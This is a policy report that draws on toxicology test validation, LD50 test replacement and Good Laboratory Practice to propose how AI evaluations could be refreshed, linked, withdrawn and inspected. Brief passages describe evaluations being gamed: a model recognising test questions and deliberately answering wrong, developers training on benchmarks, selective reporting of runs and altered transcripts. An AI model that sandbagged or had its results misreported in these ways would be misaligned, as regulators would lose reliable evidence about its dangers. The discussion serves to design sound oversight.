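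Readiness criteria are a checklist that a test has to satisfy before anyone pays for a large study. Harrill argues for them using the example of the breast cancer cell test, which was studied for seven years before the organisers gave up. The draft criteria cover whether regulators need the test, whether the developer has identified the critical steps and main sources of variation, and whether the developer's own laboratory can repeat the results. Later checks cover transfer to at least one other laboratory and an independent audit of the data. Using the checklist sacrifices little rigour, but it mainly saves time and money on tests that would have failed, because a good test still has to go through every stage, with some extra paperwork.

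A regulator can also approve a test for one narrow use. The European Medicines Agency calls this qualification. A developer asks the agency whether a method is suitable for a specific purpose in developing a medicine, and the agency's committee on human medicines gives an opinion. If the evidence is promising but incomplete, the agency may publish a letter of support. The European Food Safety Authority is funding work on a similar system, starting with nanomaterials, and the European Commission expects the proposal to be final in 2027.

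Qualification is quicker partly because one agency can decide alone. But other countries don't have to accept the results, and a developer needs a new decision to use the method for something else. In AI, an agency might accept a set of written questions only for ruling out danger from small models without tools. That would be easier to justify than claiming the questions work for every model, and it would spare the developers of small models an expensive trial.

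Legislators can also set a deadline and leave scientists to meet it. The EU's ban on cosmetics testing encouraged companies to fund alternatives, but it couldn't make the OECD work faster. The skin cell test finished its ring trial in 2010, three years before the ban was complete, but didn't become a guideline until 2015. For effects that had no replacement test, legislators accepted less safety information in order to end the animal tests. That may be reasonable for a new lipstick, because companies can keep using ingredients they already have data on. An AI developer that wants to release a model with new abilities has no equivalent fallback.

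### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The OECD began revising Guidance Document 34, its validation manual, in 2023, partly to speed up validation. By September 2025 the expert group had drafted readiness templates for laboratory tests and computer models, and it met in December 2025 to work on the text. The National Toxicology Program expects the revised document to go for approval in the 2027 review cycle, about four years after the revision began.

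In June 2026, the European Commission published a roadmap for phasing out animal tests of chemical safety. It covers 15 areas of law and proposes "safe spaces", where a company can show a regulator data from a new method in confidence without affecting its application. It also proposes wider forums where regulators, companies, scientists and campaigners can try out methods on real problems. The Commission has promised a proposal by 2027 for better use of its network of validation laboratories, and new legislation or legislative proposals for the most advanced methods by 2029.

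Čavoški, Holden and Lee (2026), in *Critical appraisal of the european commission roadmap towards phasing out animal testing*, object that the Commission set no firm dates for ending the animal tests. They also expect the Commission's focus on validating methods before regulators accept them to lengthen the timetable further. They want the EU to validate more methods itself and accept them under its own Test Methods Regulation while the OECD deliberates. This would probably be faster within the EU, but a company selling elsewhere might have to repeat the tests using a method that other countries recognise.

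In the United States, ICCVAM's support office joined the new Office of Research Innovation, Validation, and Application at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in June 2026. Some leaders of the OECD revision also work with NIH's validation network, so the OECD and the network may end up using similar readiness criteria. The new office is too recent to have shortened any validation.

### The dispute over ring trials

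Some reformers want to make ring trials optional. van der Zalm, Barroso and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies*, propose judging a test on five elements:

- fitness for a stated purpose
- relevance to human biology
- technical quality, including whether the results are repeatable
- honest and open data
- independent review

A developer would show that its own laboratory gets consistent results from the test. If others will use the test, a second laboratory with no experience of it would try it on a few coded chemicals. Each laboratory that adopted the test later would have to prove its competence.

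Their best argument is that regulators hold new tests to a standard the old ones never met. Scientists developed the rabbit eye test in 1944, and the OECD adopted it in 1981 without formal validation. While a better test waits for its ring trial, companies keep using the worse one. Van der Zalm and colleagues add that the results of a ring trial may reflect the laboratories' skill more than the test itself. They also say that Guidance Document 34 was meant to be flexible, but people came to apply it rigidly.

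Jacobs and colleagues reply that ring trials reveal faults that nobody would have thought to look for. In an early trial of a test for DNA damage in rodents, two laboratories got a negative result from a substance that should always test positive, and the five laboratories reached inconsistent conclusions. The organisers had to improve the protocol over several rounds. Their strongest argument is that Mutual Acceptance of Data depends on each country's regulators trusting the OECD's check of a method. If regulators lose confidence in that check, they will ask for repeat studies, including on animals.

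Both groups have some interest in the outcome. Van der Zalm works for the PETA Science Consortium, which opposes animal testing, although her co-authors include officials from the OECD and several US agencies. The defenders of ring trials include a British government toxicologist and scientists at large chemical and consumer goods companies, which can afford long studies more easily than small test developers.

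Suppose a hidden local problem, such as the wrong kind of dish, affects one laboratory in five. Testing at one outside laboratory would reveal it 20% of the time, testing at three would reveal it 49% of the time, and testing at five 67%. A ring trial is therefore much better than one transfer study at finding such faults, but it still misses many. Checking each new laboratory's competence would catch more, but only after regulators had approved the test.

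Jacobs and colleagues seem to have the better case when they argue that the laboratory work in a ring trial is not a major cause of delay. The skin cell test's ring trial took under a year and adoption took another five, so cutting the trial would have saved little time. At the OECD workshop in December 2022, there was limited support for lighter validation of tests that regulators use only in combination with others. Some participants suggested a compromise called technical validation, which would require evidence of relevance, repeatable results, blind testing and successful transfer to at least one inexperienced laboratory. Others wanted more time to consider it.

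The case for keeping ring trials is even stronger in AI, at least for automated evaluations, because they cost much less to repeat. An AI regulator could require three or more independent teams to take part and save time by setting a deadline for a decision.

### Validating the procedure that makes the questions

A faster ring trial still wouldn't help much if the regulator needed a new one whenever it replaced a leaked question. The regulator could instead validate the procedure for producing questions, then use the new questions it produces without repeating the whole validation. Exam boards do something similar when they write a new paper for each sitting and adjust the marks if that paper turns out harder than the last.

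Toxicologists have discussed a limited version of this. In comments before the 2022 workshop, one suggestion was to replace the fixed list of reference chemicals with a larger pool from which developers could choose, as long as their selection met set criteria, such as covering different strengths and chemical properties. The OECD also reports a suggestion to add chemicals to the reference set as laboratories gain experience with a test.

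Take a test that asks a model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Validating the way its questions are made might involve four steps:

1. Experts write a specification that covers the topics, the types of mistake, the range of difficulty, the tools a model may use, the scoring, and the grounds for rejecting a question.
2. Several teams use the specification to write separate batches, without seeing each other's questions.
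3. The organisers give every batch to the same human experts and the same frozen models (saved copies that no longer change), and check that the scores agree within a limit set in advance.
4. They compare the models' scores with the results of trials in which people try to do practical laboratory work with each model's help.

The last step is the slowest, so skipping it at later refreshes would save the most time. No AI regulator appears to have validated a procedure like this yet, and the support for it so far comes from reasoning and from the comparison with exams and chemicals.

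The frozen models matter because batches will differ by chance. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly on average and each batch has 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between its scores on two batches is about 4.9 percentage points. Even with a good procedure, the model's scores on two batches could therefore be nearly 10 points apart. Running the frozen models on both batches shows how hard each batch is, so the regulator can adjust the pass mark.

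Toxicologists use the same method when they measure how long a substance lasts in the environment. Results for one substance can vary by orders of magnitude between tests, so they compare it with a reference substance whose behaviour they know well. Davenport and colleagues warn that such comparisons hold only for substances that respond to the same influences. Likewise, a batch that is easier for last year's models may not be easier for a new model that works differently.

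At each refresh, the regulator would still have to check several things:

| What to check | How |
|---|---|
| The answers are right and the questions clear | Outside experts answer a sample without seeing the official answers |
| The difficulty has not shifted | Frozen models answer the old and new batches |
| The batch covers the same abilities | A reviewer compares the topics and types of mistake with the specification |
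| The scoring works | Staff submit answers that they know to be right or wrong |
| The old questions have not leaked | Staff look for new models that do much better on the old batch when frozen models do not |
| Strong models can still be told apart | The best scores remain well below the ceiling |

All of this could plausibly take a few weeks. China already requires companies to refresh their test questions every month, but the rule doesn't require them to show that the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

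New questions of the same difficulty solve the problem of leaks but not saturation. To keep up with better models, the procedure also has to produce harder questions, for example by hiding the mistake among more steps or making it depend on two steps that look correct separately. The organisers would need to validate the whole range of difficulty at the start. Every existing model would fail the hardest questions, so the organisers could check those only with human experts and would have to assume the results carry over to future models. Once the best models reached the top of the validated range, the regulator would need a new study.

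A developer with a copy of the specification could also write thousands of practice questions and train a model on them. The model might then improve at this type of puzzle without becoming much more useful in a laboratory. The regulator could show the specification only to independent reviewers. This would make it harder to train for the test, but also harder for other countries to trust the results.

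A new kind of capability is a more serious problem, because it can mean that scores on the questions no longer indicate how much a model could contribute to harm. Suppose the original trials used models that could only read and write text, but a later model can watch a beginner through a camera and correct their hand movements. Its score on written mistakes might be no higher than before, and it could pass all six checks in the table, yet be far more helpful to someone trying to make a pathogen. The same could happen with a model that operates laboratory robots, or with a large team of agents that divide the work. Scores would also become misleading if a model recognised the questions as a test and deliberately got them wrong.

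The regulator therefore has to specify in advance which changes require a new validation. New inputs, new tools and new ways of working with other models are fairly easy to spot. To catch less obvious changes, the regulator could repeat a small trial with people for each major generation of models and check that scores on the written tests still predict the results. A trial with about a dozen participants would detect a large change in how much a model helps them, but could easily miss a moderate one.

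## How tests are revised and withdrawn

A regulator that repeats its trials with people may find that a test's scores no longer predict how much a model helps the participants. It then has to withdraw the test, which chemical regulators have found hard. The OECD adopted its first replacement for the classical poisoning test in 1992 but kept the old test on its list for another ten years.

### The LD50 test and its critics

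An LD50 is the single dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that would kill half of a group of animals. The pharmacologist J. W. Trevan introduced the LD50 test in 1927 to standardise the strength of dangerous drugs. Laboratory staff gave groups of animals different doses and calculated the LD50 from the number that died in each group. The test could use up to 150 animals per substance, according to *Analysis of Public Oral Toxicity Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014* (Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues, 2016).

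The OECD adopted a smaller version in May 1981 as Guideline 401, one of its first guidelines. It used 30 animals, and a 1987 revision cut this to 20, according to the OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines and the Deletion of One* (2001).

By 1981 toxicologists already had strong scientific objections to the LD50 test. Luechtefeld and colleagues quote the toxicologist Gerhard Zbinden, who called it little more than "a ritual mass execution of animals". The LD50 varies with the animals' strain, age, sex and diet, and with room temperature and caging, so it is not a fixed property of the chemical. It also poorly predicts the dose that would kill a person. Most purposes need only a rough figure, which a laboratory can get from far fewer animals.

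European law, however, had just begun to rely on the LD50. Carstensen, Knudsen and Meyer describe a directive, in force from September 1981, that classed a chemical as very toxic if its LD50 was below 25 mg/kg, toxic below 200 and harmful below 2,000. Regulators needed an LD50 to classify a chemical, but seldom a precise one, because each limit was eight to ten times the one below it.

### An answer from seven rats

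The OECD adopted three replacements in the 1990s and revised them in 2001. The figures in the table describe the revised versions and come from the OECD's *Guidance Document on Acute Oral Toxicity Testing* (2001).

| Guideline | First adopted | Method | Usual number of animals | Usual deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420, fixed dose procedure | 1992 | Groups get one of a few set doses, and staff look for clear signs of poisoning | 5–7 | 1 | A range for the LD50 |
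| 423, acute toxic class method | 1996 | Groups of three get one of a few set doses, and staff count deaths | 7 | 2–3 | A range for the LD50 |
| 425, up-and-down procedure | 1998 | Staff dose one animal at a time and use each result to choose the next dose | 6–9 | 2–3 | A single LD50 with a confidence interval |

The up-and-down procedure shows most clearly how a test can use fewer animals. If staff know nothing about the substance, they give the first rat 175 mg/kg. If it dies, the next rat gets a dose about 3.2 times lower, and if it survives, the next dose is 3.2 times higher. Staff usually wait 48 hours between rats. The guideline itself, the OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity – Up-and-Down Procedure* (2001), includes this example:

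| Rat | Dose (mg/kg) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | Died |
| 2 | 55 | Died |
| 3 | 17.5 | Survived |
| 4 | 55 | Died |
| 5 | 17.5 | Survived |
| 6 | 55 | Died |
| 7 | 17.5 | Survived |

The test stops here because the outcome has changed five times in six consecutive rats. A rough estimate of the LD50 is the geometric mean of the last six doses, √(55 × 17.5), or about 31 mg/kg. The final calculation also counts the first rat, which lowers the estimate to about 30. Every rat given 55 mg/kg or more died and every rat given 17.5 survived, so the LD50 is probably between those two doses. Under the 1981 directive the substance would count as toxic, though the lower end of that range counts as "very toxic".

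The procedure needs few animals because it soon settles on doses near the LD50, where the outcome is hardest to predict and so each result is more informative. A rat given ten times the LD50 will almost certainly die, so it provides only about a fifth as much information as a rat given the LD50, on the guideline's default assumption about how much rats differ in sensitivity. In the classical test, staff chose the doses for whole groups in advance, and many of the deaths were predictable.

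The up-and-down procedure is slower than the older methods. The example would take 26 days, with 48 hours between rats and 14 days of observation after the last dose. *Improved up-and-down procedure for acute toxicity measurement with reliable LD50* gives a range of 20 to 42 days, compared with 14 for the older methods. The procedure is also impractical for substances that take five days or more to kill.

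### Ten years side by side

The replacements used fewer animals than the old test, but they did not give some regulators all the information the old test had. Some regulators of pesticides and consumer products wanted a single LD50 with a confidence interval, but Guidelines 420 and 423 gave only a range. A few wanted data on doses up to 5,000 mg/kg. Some countries estimated the toxicity of a mixture with a formula that needed a single LD50 for each ingredient, so they couldn't use a range. A company that sold worldwide therefore had good reason to keep running the old test.

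In June 1999, the OECD's chemicals committees concluded that the replacements could not meet all of these needs. They also found that Guideline 401 didn't always meet them, so regulators had been holding the new tests to a higher standard than the old one met.

The OECD decided to revise all three replacements before deleting the old test, Guideline 401. Questions about mixtures and possible legal problems delayed the work, and the EU's scientific advisers on alternative methods issued a statement of concern about the delay, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Acute toxicity*. Britain restricted the test without waiting for the OECD to delete it. From September 1998, its amended law on animal experiments ruled out licences to use the test to meet international requirements, and the government promised to change or revoke any it had issued since then (UK Parliament, *HL Deb 21 October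 1999*).

The OECD announced in November 2000 that its members had agreed to delete the test. In its press release (OECD, 2000), it confused the test with the Draize test, which uses rabbits' eyes. The revised replacements came into force on December 17, 2001, and the deletion took effect on December 17, 2002. The OECD allowed a year between the two so that laboratories and governments could get used to the new methods.

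### What deletion changed

A Guideline 401 study that began before the deletion date is still guaranteed acceptance under Mutual Acceptance of Data, even if the company submits it years later. Regulators may accept a study that began afterwards, but they don't have to, and the company may need to repeat the work with one of the newer methods. Ending the guarantee removed the main reason to run the test, although the OECD did not ban it.

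Old results remained in use for much longer. Luechtefeld and colleagues analysed 13,832 oral toxicity studies that companies had submitted under REACH by December 2014, twelve years after the deletion, and found that 75% had followed Guideline 401. This is reasonable for chemicals because a substance's toxicity does not change over time.

Combining old and new results is harder. Different methods used on the same substance agreed at least 75% of the time on whether its LD50 was above or below 2,000 mg/kg, while repeats with the same method agreed more than 90% of the time. The 75% figure, from comparing Guidelines 401 and 423, is not very impressive. About 77% of the registered substances had no label indicating an LD50 below 2,000 mg/kg, and two methods that sorted substances at random in those proportions would agree 64% of the time. Guidelines 423 and 425 also tended to give lower LD50s,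 probably because of how they choose doses and calculate the result. Anyone who compared chemicals tested in 1990 with chemicals tested in 2010 could therefore mistake a change of method for a change in toxicity.

The classical design also remained in use outside Guideline 401. The standard inhalation test, Guideline 403, still followed a similar strategy after the oral test was withdrawn, according to *A statistical evaluation of the effects of gender differences*. A US rule on industrial chemicals, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *TSCA acute oral toxicity*, lists the newer OECD methods but still describes a preliminary test on ten animals, whereas Guideline 425 needs at most five for the same purpose.

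### Clearing out the genetic toxicity tests

In 2014 the OECD deleted six guidelines at once, with much less controversy. The guidelines, adopted between 1984 and 1986, covered tests for genetic damage. One used fruit flies, two used yeast and one looked for coloured spots on the coats of mice. In March 2010 an expert group had begun to review every guideline in the field and decide which to update or delete.

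According to the OECD (2016) overview of the revision, tests were deleted because regulators rarely asked for them, because long experience had shown that a few core tests were enough, or because newer tests did the same job better. The experts also preferred tests on mammalian cells to tests on yeast and insects because mammalian cells are closer to human biology. They dropped another test, which measures exchanges between the two copies of a chromosome, because nobody understood well enough what caused the exchanges.

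Laboratories had 18 months' notice, during which they could go ahead with studies they had already planned and regulators would accept the results. After that, laboratories were not supposed to start new studies with a deleted method, but regulators could keep using the old results. The OECD keeps the deleted guidelines on its website because a toxicologist reading a study from 1990 may need to know how the laboratory did it. The page for the OECD's *Test No. 484*, the mouse spot test, gives the deletion date and links to the full text.

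The OECD kept two other tests that met most of the criteria, including one that needs 500 male mice from the first generation of offspring at each dose. It left both unchanged because some agencies still found them useful. So a few agencies could keep a test on the list for everyone, even during a routine removal of old tests.

The review also revised six of the older guidelines. Five had gone 17 or 18 years without a revision, and the sixth had gone 31. Two newer guidelines, from 2010 and 2011, got their first revisions within two to four years.

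### Why outdated tests persist

One of the better reasons to keep a test is that new results can be compared with old ones. A toxicologist who has LD50s for thousands of chemicals can immediately see how toxic a new chemical is relative to the others, and would lose some of that ability by switching to a new method. AI researchers have the same reason to keep running a benchmark that was used on older models, even when it no longer distinguishes between the newest ones.

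Companies also worry that one regulator will refuse the new test. Suppose a company sells in ten countries, and each country's regulator has a 95% chance of accepting results from the new test. If the regulators decide independently, the chance that all ten accept is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). One refusal could mean paying for a second study and delaying a launch, so running the old test is the cautious choice even when each regulator seems likely to accept the new one.

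Past spending on a test can also make it harder to replace. Laboratories that have trained staff and built up records of normal results for one test have to start again with a new one. An AI evaluator that has paid specialists to complete dozens of 32-hour tasks will likewise be reluctant to retire the tasks after a year. This spending can make people slower to look for faults in a test, even though it is no reason to trust the results.

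Finally, a test may stay in use because a law names it. The US Federal Hazardous Substances Act still defines "highly toxic" partly by the deaths of white rats, and the OECD's deletion of a test doesn't change that. A legal cut-off can have a similar effect even if the law doesn't describe a method. While the European toxicity classes depended on an LD50, a replacement test had to produce an LD50, or at least a range that fitted the classes.

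### A withdrawal rule for AI tests

The OECD decides on deletions case by case and has no automatic trigger. Guideline 401 lasted 21 years, and the genetic toxicity review took four years to reach its first deletions. An AI regulator would have to decide much faster, so it would help to agree on the triggers before anyone knows which test will meet them. At least three seem necessary, and each calls for a different response:

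| Trigger | What the regulator sees | What happens to the old test | What happens to the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Leading models score near the ceiling, or none scores low enough for the test to rule out a danger | It runs beside the new test for a short time | The regulator converts it to the new test |
| Leaked items | New models do much better on the old questions than on fresh ones of equal difficulty | Only frozen models from before the leak take it | The regulator converts it using those frozen models |
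| Failed recheck | Scores no longer predict the results of trials with people | It stops at once | The regulator sets a new one from new trials |

For tests that rank models, the saturation index described earlier could serve as the first trigger, provided the regulator also checks that scores are near the ceiling. It wouldn't work for a test meant to rule out danger, which can become inconclusive long before models reach the ceiling. Such a test may still be useful for smaller models, so the regulator could withdraw it only for the most capable models.

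If the old test has leaked, comparing current models' scores on the old and new tests would be misleading, because their scores on the old test are inflated. Frozen models that finished training before the leak don't have this problem. If the old test has failed a recheck, converting its pass mark is pointless because the mark no longer corresponds to a known level of danger.

#### The overlap

During the OECD's phase-out year, a company could choose between the old test and the new ones. An AI developer would probably choose whichever test its model did better on, so developers should have to run both on every model. Until a fixed date, the regulator could keep enforcing the old pass mark and only record the new scores.

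The OECD's notice periods of 12 and 18 months are too long for AI because models improve so quickly. Two or three months is more realistic. Evaluators can run the frozen models in days, and developers can use the remaining time to adapt their systems to the new test.

#### Earlier results

Results recorded before a test became saturated can stand, because the test was sound when the models took it. After a leak, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is still reassuring, but a good score on a test of safe behaviour is not. The regulator should therefore recheck any model still in use that passed a leaked test of safe behaviour, and do the same after a failed recheck.

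Under the OECD's rule, a study counts if it began before the test's deletion date. An AI developer could easily exploit such a rule by running the old test on an unfinished version of its next model just before the deadline, then claiming the result for the finished model. A result should therefore cover only the version that the evaluators tested.

#### The archive

A public archive would include the procedure for each withdrawn test, the reason for withdrawing it, the dates, and the data linking it to its successor. The regulator could also publish most of the retired questions, so that outsiders could look for mistakes like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. It would have to hold back anything that could help someone make a weapon or attack a network, and any questions it planned to reuse.

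Publishing retired questions gives developers more material to practise on. The regulator would also need lasting access to the frozen models, because if a developer shuts down an old model and nobody else has a copy, evaluators can't run it on the next test.

### Linking an old test to a new one

One method that exam boards use to compare marks from different papers is item response theory, which puts people's ability and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies a version of it to whole benchmarks. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is:

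Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. For example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

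Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored 80% on ARC-AGI, and the regulator wanted to switch to a harder test. It has two frozen models with capabilities of 145 and 150, which score 20% and 35% on the new test. It can then convert the pass mark:

1. Capability at the old pass mark: 145.4 + ln(0.80/0.20) / 0.21 ≈ 152
2. Slope of the new test: [ln(0.35/0.65) − ln(0.20/0.80)] / (150 − 145) ≈ 0.153
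3. Difficulty of the new test: 145 + ln(0.80/0.20) / 0.153 ≈ 154
4. Expected score on the new test at a capability of 152: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.153 × (152 − 154))) ≈ 42%

A score of 42% on the new test corresponds to 80% on the old one. If the regulator had kept the threshold at 80%, a model would have needed a capability of about 163 to trigger the safeguards, 11 points higher than before.

In practice, however, two models are too few to link the tests. If the new test had 200 questions, the better model's score could easily be three percentage points higher or lower by chance, and the converted pass mark would then be 47% or 38%. The error is large partly because the old pass mark is above both models' scores, so the regulator has to extrapolate. It should use more models, including some that score above the old mark.

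The models also need middling scores on both tests, because a question that a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly provides only about 12% as much information about its capability as one it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The up-and-down procedure uses doses near the LD50 for the same reason. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its adjusted benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%.

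This makes it hard to link to a new, very difficult test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) suspect in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them. A regulator could reduce this problem by including some questions that existing models can answer.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-developed example of linking in AI. Ho and colleagues, whose work Google DeepMind funded, describe the original method. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations. The method can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as scores from other models link the benchmarks they were run on. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

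The units of Epoch AI's capability scale are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It then jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope, and publishes a 90% interval for every other model.

Researchers with different data get broadly similar results. *Messier* (2026), a dataset of AI agents' results, uses a simpler form of item response theory to rank 74 models, and its ranking has a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's. That is close enough for studying trends, but it usually means that about one pair of models in six is in the opposite order. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which measures how the price of AI services changes as quality improves, uses a more careful method to link older and newer models. It first fits its scale to ten anchor benchmarks that connect the two groups and still distinguish between recent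 models.

The index could also help a regulator decide when to start work on a replacement test. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models improve by 0.55 units a year on their own scale, or roughly 13 to 16 points a year on the index. ARC-AGI is useful for scores between 20% and 80%, a range that spans about 13 index points, so leading models would cross it in about a year. The same range on WeirdML spans about 35 points, which would take more than two years. A test whose scores rise more steeply with capability distinguishes similar models more precisely but needs replacing sooner.

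Suppose scores on a test rise as steeply as they did on ARC-AGI, and a replacement takes six months to build and validate. In that time, the best model's score would rise from 50% to between 80% and 84%. The regulator would therefore have to start work on the replacement when the best model scored about 50%, while the old test still seemed to be working well.

A regulator couldn't use the index as a danger test, because it measures general capability, and two models with the same overall score can have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse than predicted on a benchmark involving images. A regulator that used a general index to convert the pass mark of a biology test could easily set the wrong mark for a model unusually strong or weak in biology. It would need a separate scale for each danger, and would have far fewer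 tests and models to build each one from.

The index is also affected by faults in its benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can train models for particular benchmarks, making the models look more capable than they are. Developers may also publish only their best results, which Epoch AI tries to offset by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent tests.

### Predictability and lobbying

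Developers could reasonably object that frequent changes make it hard to know what the law requires. A chemical company could rely on Guideline 401 for two decades, but under this scheme an AI developer might face different questions with every release. Linking helps because the capability level that triggers extra duties stays the same when the questions change, as in the example, where it is 152 before and after the switch. The regulator could also limit changes to two fixed dates a year, except after a leak or a failed recheck.

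The scale also has to stay fixed. Epoch AI recalculates its whole index as new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Researchers can accept this, but a developer could not plan around a legal threshold that moved in the same way. A regulator would have to freeze the scale on a published date and announce any later recalculation in advance.

Some uncertainty would remain for models close to the pass mark. The regulator could treat scores within the margin of error of that mark as borderline, as Guideline 497 does for skin allergy tests, and ask for a longer test. The regulator still couldn't give developers the questions in advance.

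Developers may also lobby to get rid of tests they fail. They might argue that the questions were faulty or had leaked, and they would sometimes be right. In those cases, the regulator should remove the bad questions from every model's score, including those of models that passed, and publish the reason. Objections a developer raises before it knows its result deserve more weight than those it raises afterwards.

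Saturation is a more awkward argument for withdrawing a test, because high scores on a test of dangerous abilities may be correct. If every leading model scores high, developers can say that the test no longer distinguishes between them and should go, but dropping it would also remove the warning. The regulator should therefore keep the old pass mark in force until a harder test is ready and it has converted the mark to the new test. Developers would have a strong interest in how it did this. In the example, keeping the 80% figure would have looked like continuity, but it would have exempted models that were roughly eight to ten months more advanced.

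Developers may also lobby to keep a test, especially an easy one that they know how to pass. The OECD's process would make this easy, since objections from a few agencies were enough to save two outdated genetic toxicity tests. If triggers for withdrawal were set in advance, the test would be withdrawn unless someone could show that the evidence behind the trigger was wrong.

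## How the organisations that run the tests are licensed and inspected

Good tests and firm rules for withdrawing old ones are no use if the people who run the tests make up the results. Toxicologists learned this from Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a company near Chicago that manufacturers hired to test their drugs, pesticides and household chemicals. By common estimates, it did more than a third of all toxicology testing in the United States.

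In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), noticed that data in one of the laboratory's rat studies of the painkiller naproxen couldn't be right. Investigators then found invented results, and records that listed rats as dead and later as alive. In one animal room, a faulty watering system drenched the cages, and so many rats died and rotted that technicians used the abbreviation TBD, for "too badly decomposed". Government reviewers later judged most of the studies they checked to be invalid, and manufacturers had to repeat tests on products already on sale. In 1983 a federal jury convicted three of the laboratory's former managers of fraud.

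The laboratory's methods were mostly standard for the time and would have given useful results if staff had followed them. The laboratory was an outside contractor, so hiring a third party had not prevented bad data.

### How Good Laboratory Practice works

The FDA issued its rules on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in December 1978, and the OECD adopted an international version in 1981. The rules are meant to let an inspector who was never in the laboratory reconstruct a study years later.

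Before a laboratory starts a study using the mouse test for skin allergy, for example, it writes a study plan that sets out the doses, the number of mice, the measurements and the dates. One named person, the study director, signs the plan and is responsible for the whole study. To change the plan, the director must add a dated amendment that gives the reason. Staff record accidents, such as a missed dose, as deviations.

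Staff write down each measurement when they make it, with the date and their initials, and these first records are the raw data. Staff can correct a mistake, but the original entry has to stay legible.

The laboratory's quality assurance unit consists of people who are not working on the study. They check the plan, watch some of the important steps and compare the final report with the raw data. They add a signed statement to the report, giving the dates of their inspections. The laboratory then archives the plan, the raw data, the report and any samples worth keeping.

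Government inspectors visit the laboratory, typically every two or three years in OECD countries. They check its staff, equipment and procedures, and audit individual studies by tracing the reported results back to the raw data. A regulator who has doubts about a particular study can ask for an audit of it.

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) makes fraud harder mainly because a false result has to match many other records. Someone who invents a mouse's weight also needs plausible entries for the balance, the feed and the person on duty that day. But a determined laboratory can still falsify results. In the 1990s the owner of Craven Laboratories in Texas went to prison after his staff falsified tests for pesticide residues on food crops.

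### What GLP does not check

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) inspectors do not check whether a laboratory ran the right test. A laboratory can test a substance on a strain of rat that barely responds to it, and the study will still have GLP status if the laboratory followed every rule.

Critics made a similar allegation in the dispute over bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastics that mimics the hormone oestrogen. In 2009 a large group of academic scientists objected that American and European regulators had relied on a few industry-funded GLP studies and given little weight to many university studies that found harm at low doses. They also said the rats in one of the GLP studies were insensitive to oestrogen. Defenders replied that the GLP studies used more animals and kept full records, while many of the university studies were small and hard to check.

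In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its safe daily intake of bisphenol A (BPA) by a factor of 20,000, mainly because of effects on immune cells in animals. Germany's risk assessment institute disputed the new figure. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules could not have settled the argument, because the two sides disagreed about which effects mattered and which animals would show them.

AI regulators could easily make the same mistake. If an inspector confirms that a developer ran a saturated set of questions as planned, the developer can truthfully call the evaluation "independently inspected", even though its results no longer rule anything out.

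### Keeping records of an AI evaluation

An AI version of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) would be cheaper in some ways than the original, because a computer can keep most of the records. Before a run, the evaluator would file a plan listing the model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring method. One named person would be responsible for the evaluation, and staff outside the team would check the report against the logs.

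The logs have to cover every run, including those the evaluator abandoned. Suppose a model must score below a set mark to pass a test for dangerous capabilities, and its true score is exactly at that mark. Each run then has an even chance of passing. A developer that ran the test five times with fresh questions and reported only the lowest score would pass about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵) without falsifying any score.

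An inspector could also rescore a sample of the model's answers. If a developer had altered 5% of the transcripts, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered transcript. Unlike a toxicologist, who can't repeat a study on the same rats, the inspector could run the evaluation again if the developer had kept a frozen copy of the model.

Inspection of this kind would be much less effective against weak elicitation. A team that tried a few obvious prompts and gave up would still have complete, accurate logs. To notice the problem, the inspector would need enough expertise to see what the team should have tried, and would then be judging the team's method.

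### The licence for private verifiers

American lawmakers have proposed licensing evaluators partly on the quality of their methods, which GLP inspectors do not assess. Under the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, CAISI would have licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check a developer's safety claims and practices. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, CAISI could revoke a licence for a material failure of independence, breaking the rules, or "obsolete methods".

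The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) kept that idea, made it stricter and divided the work in two. Every large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework, which is close to what a GLP inspector does. The very largest would also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework was good enough. These are developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, or roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

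To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan listing the benchmarks and other methods it meant to use, the qualifications of its staff, and how it would update its methods as AI develops. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The IVO would then report on each client at least every six months, sending the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before the government saw it.

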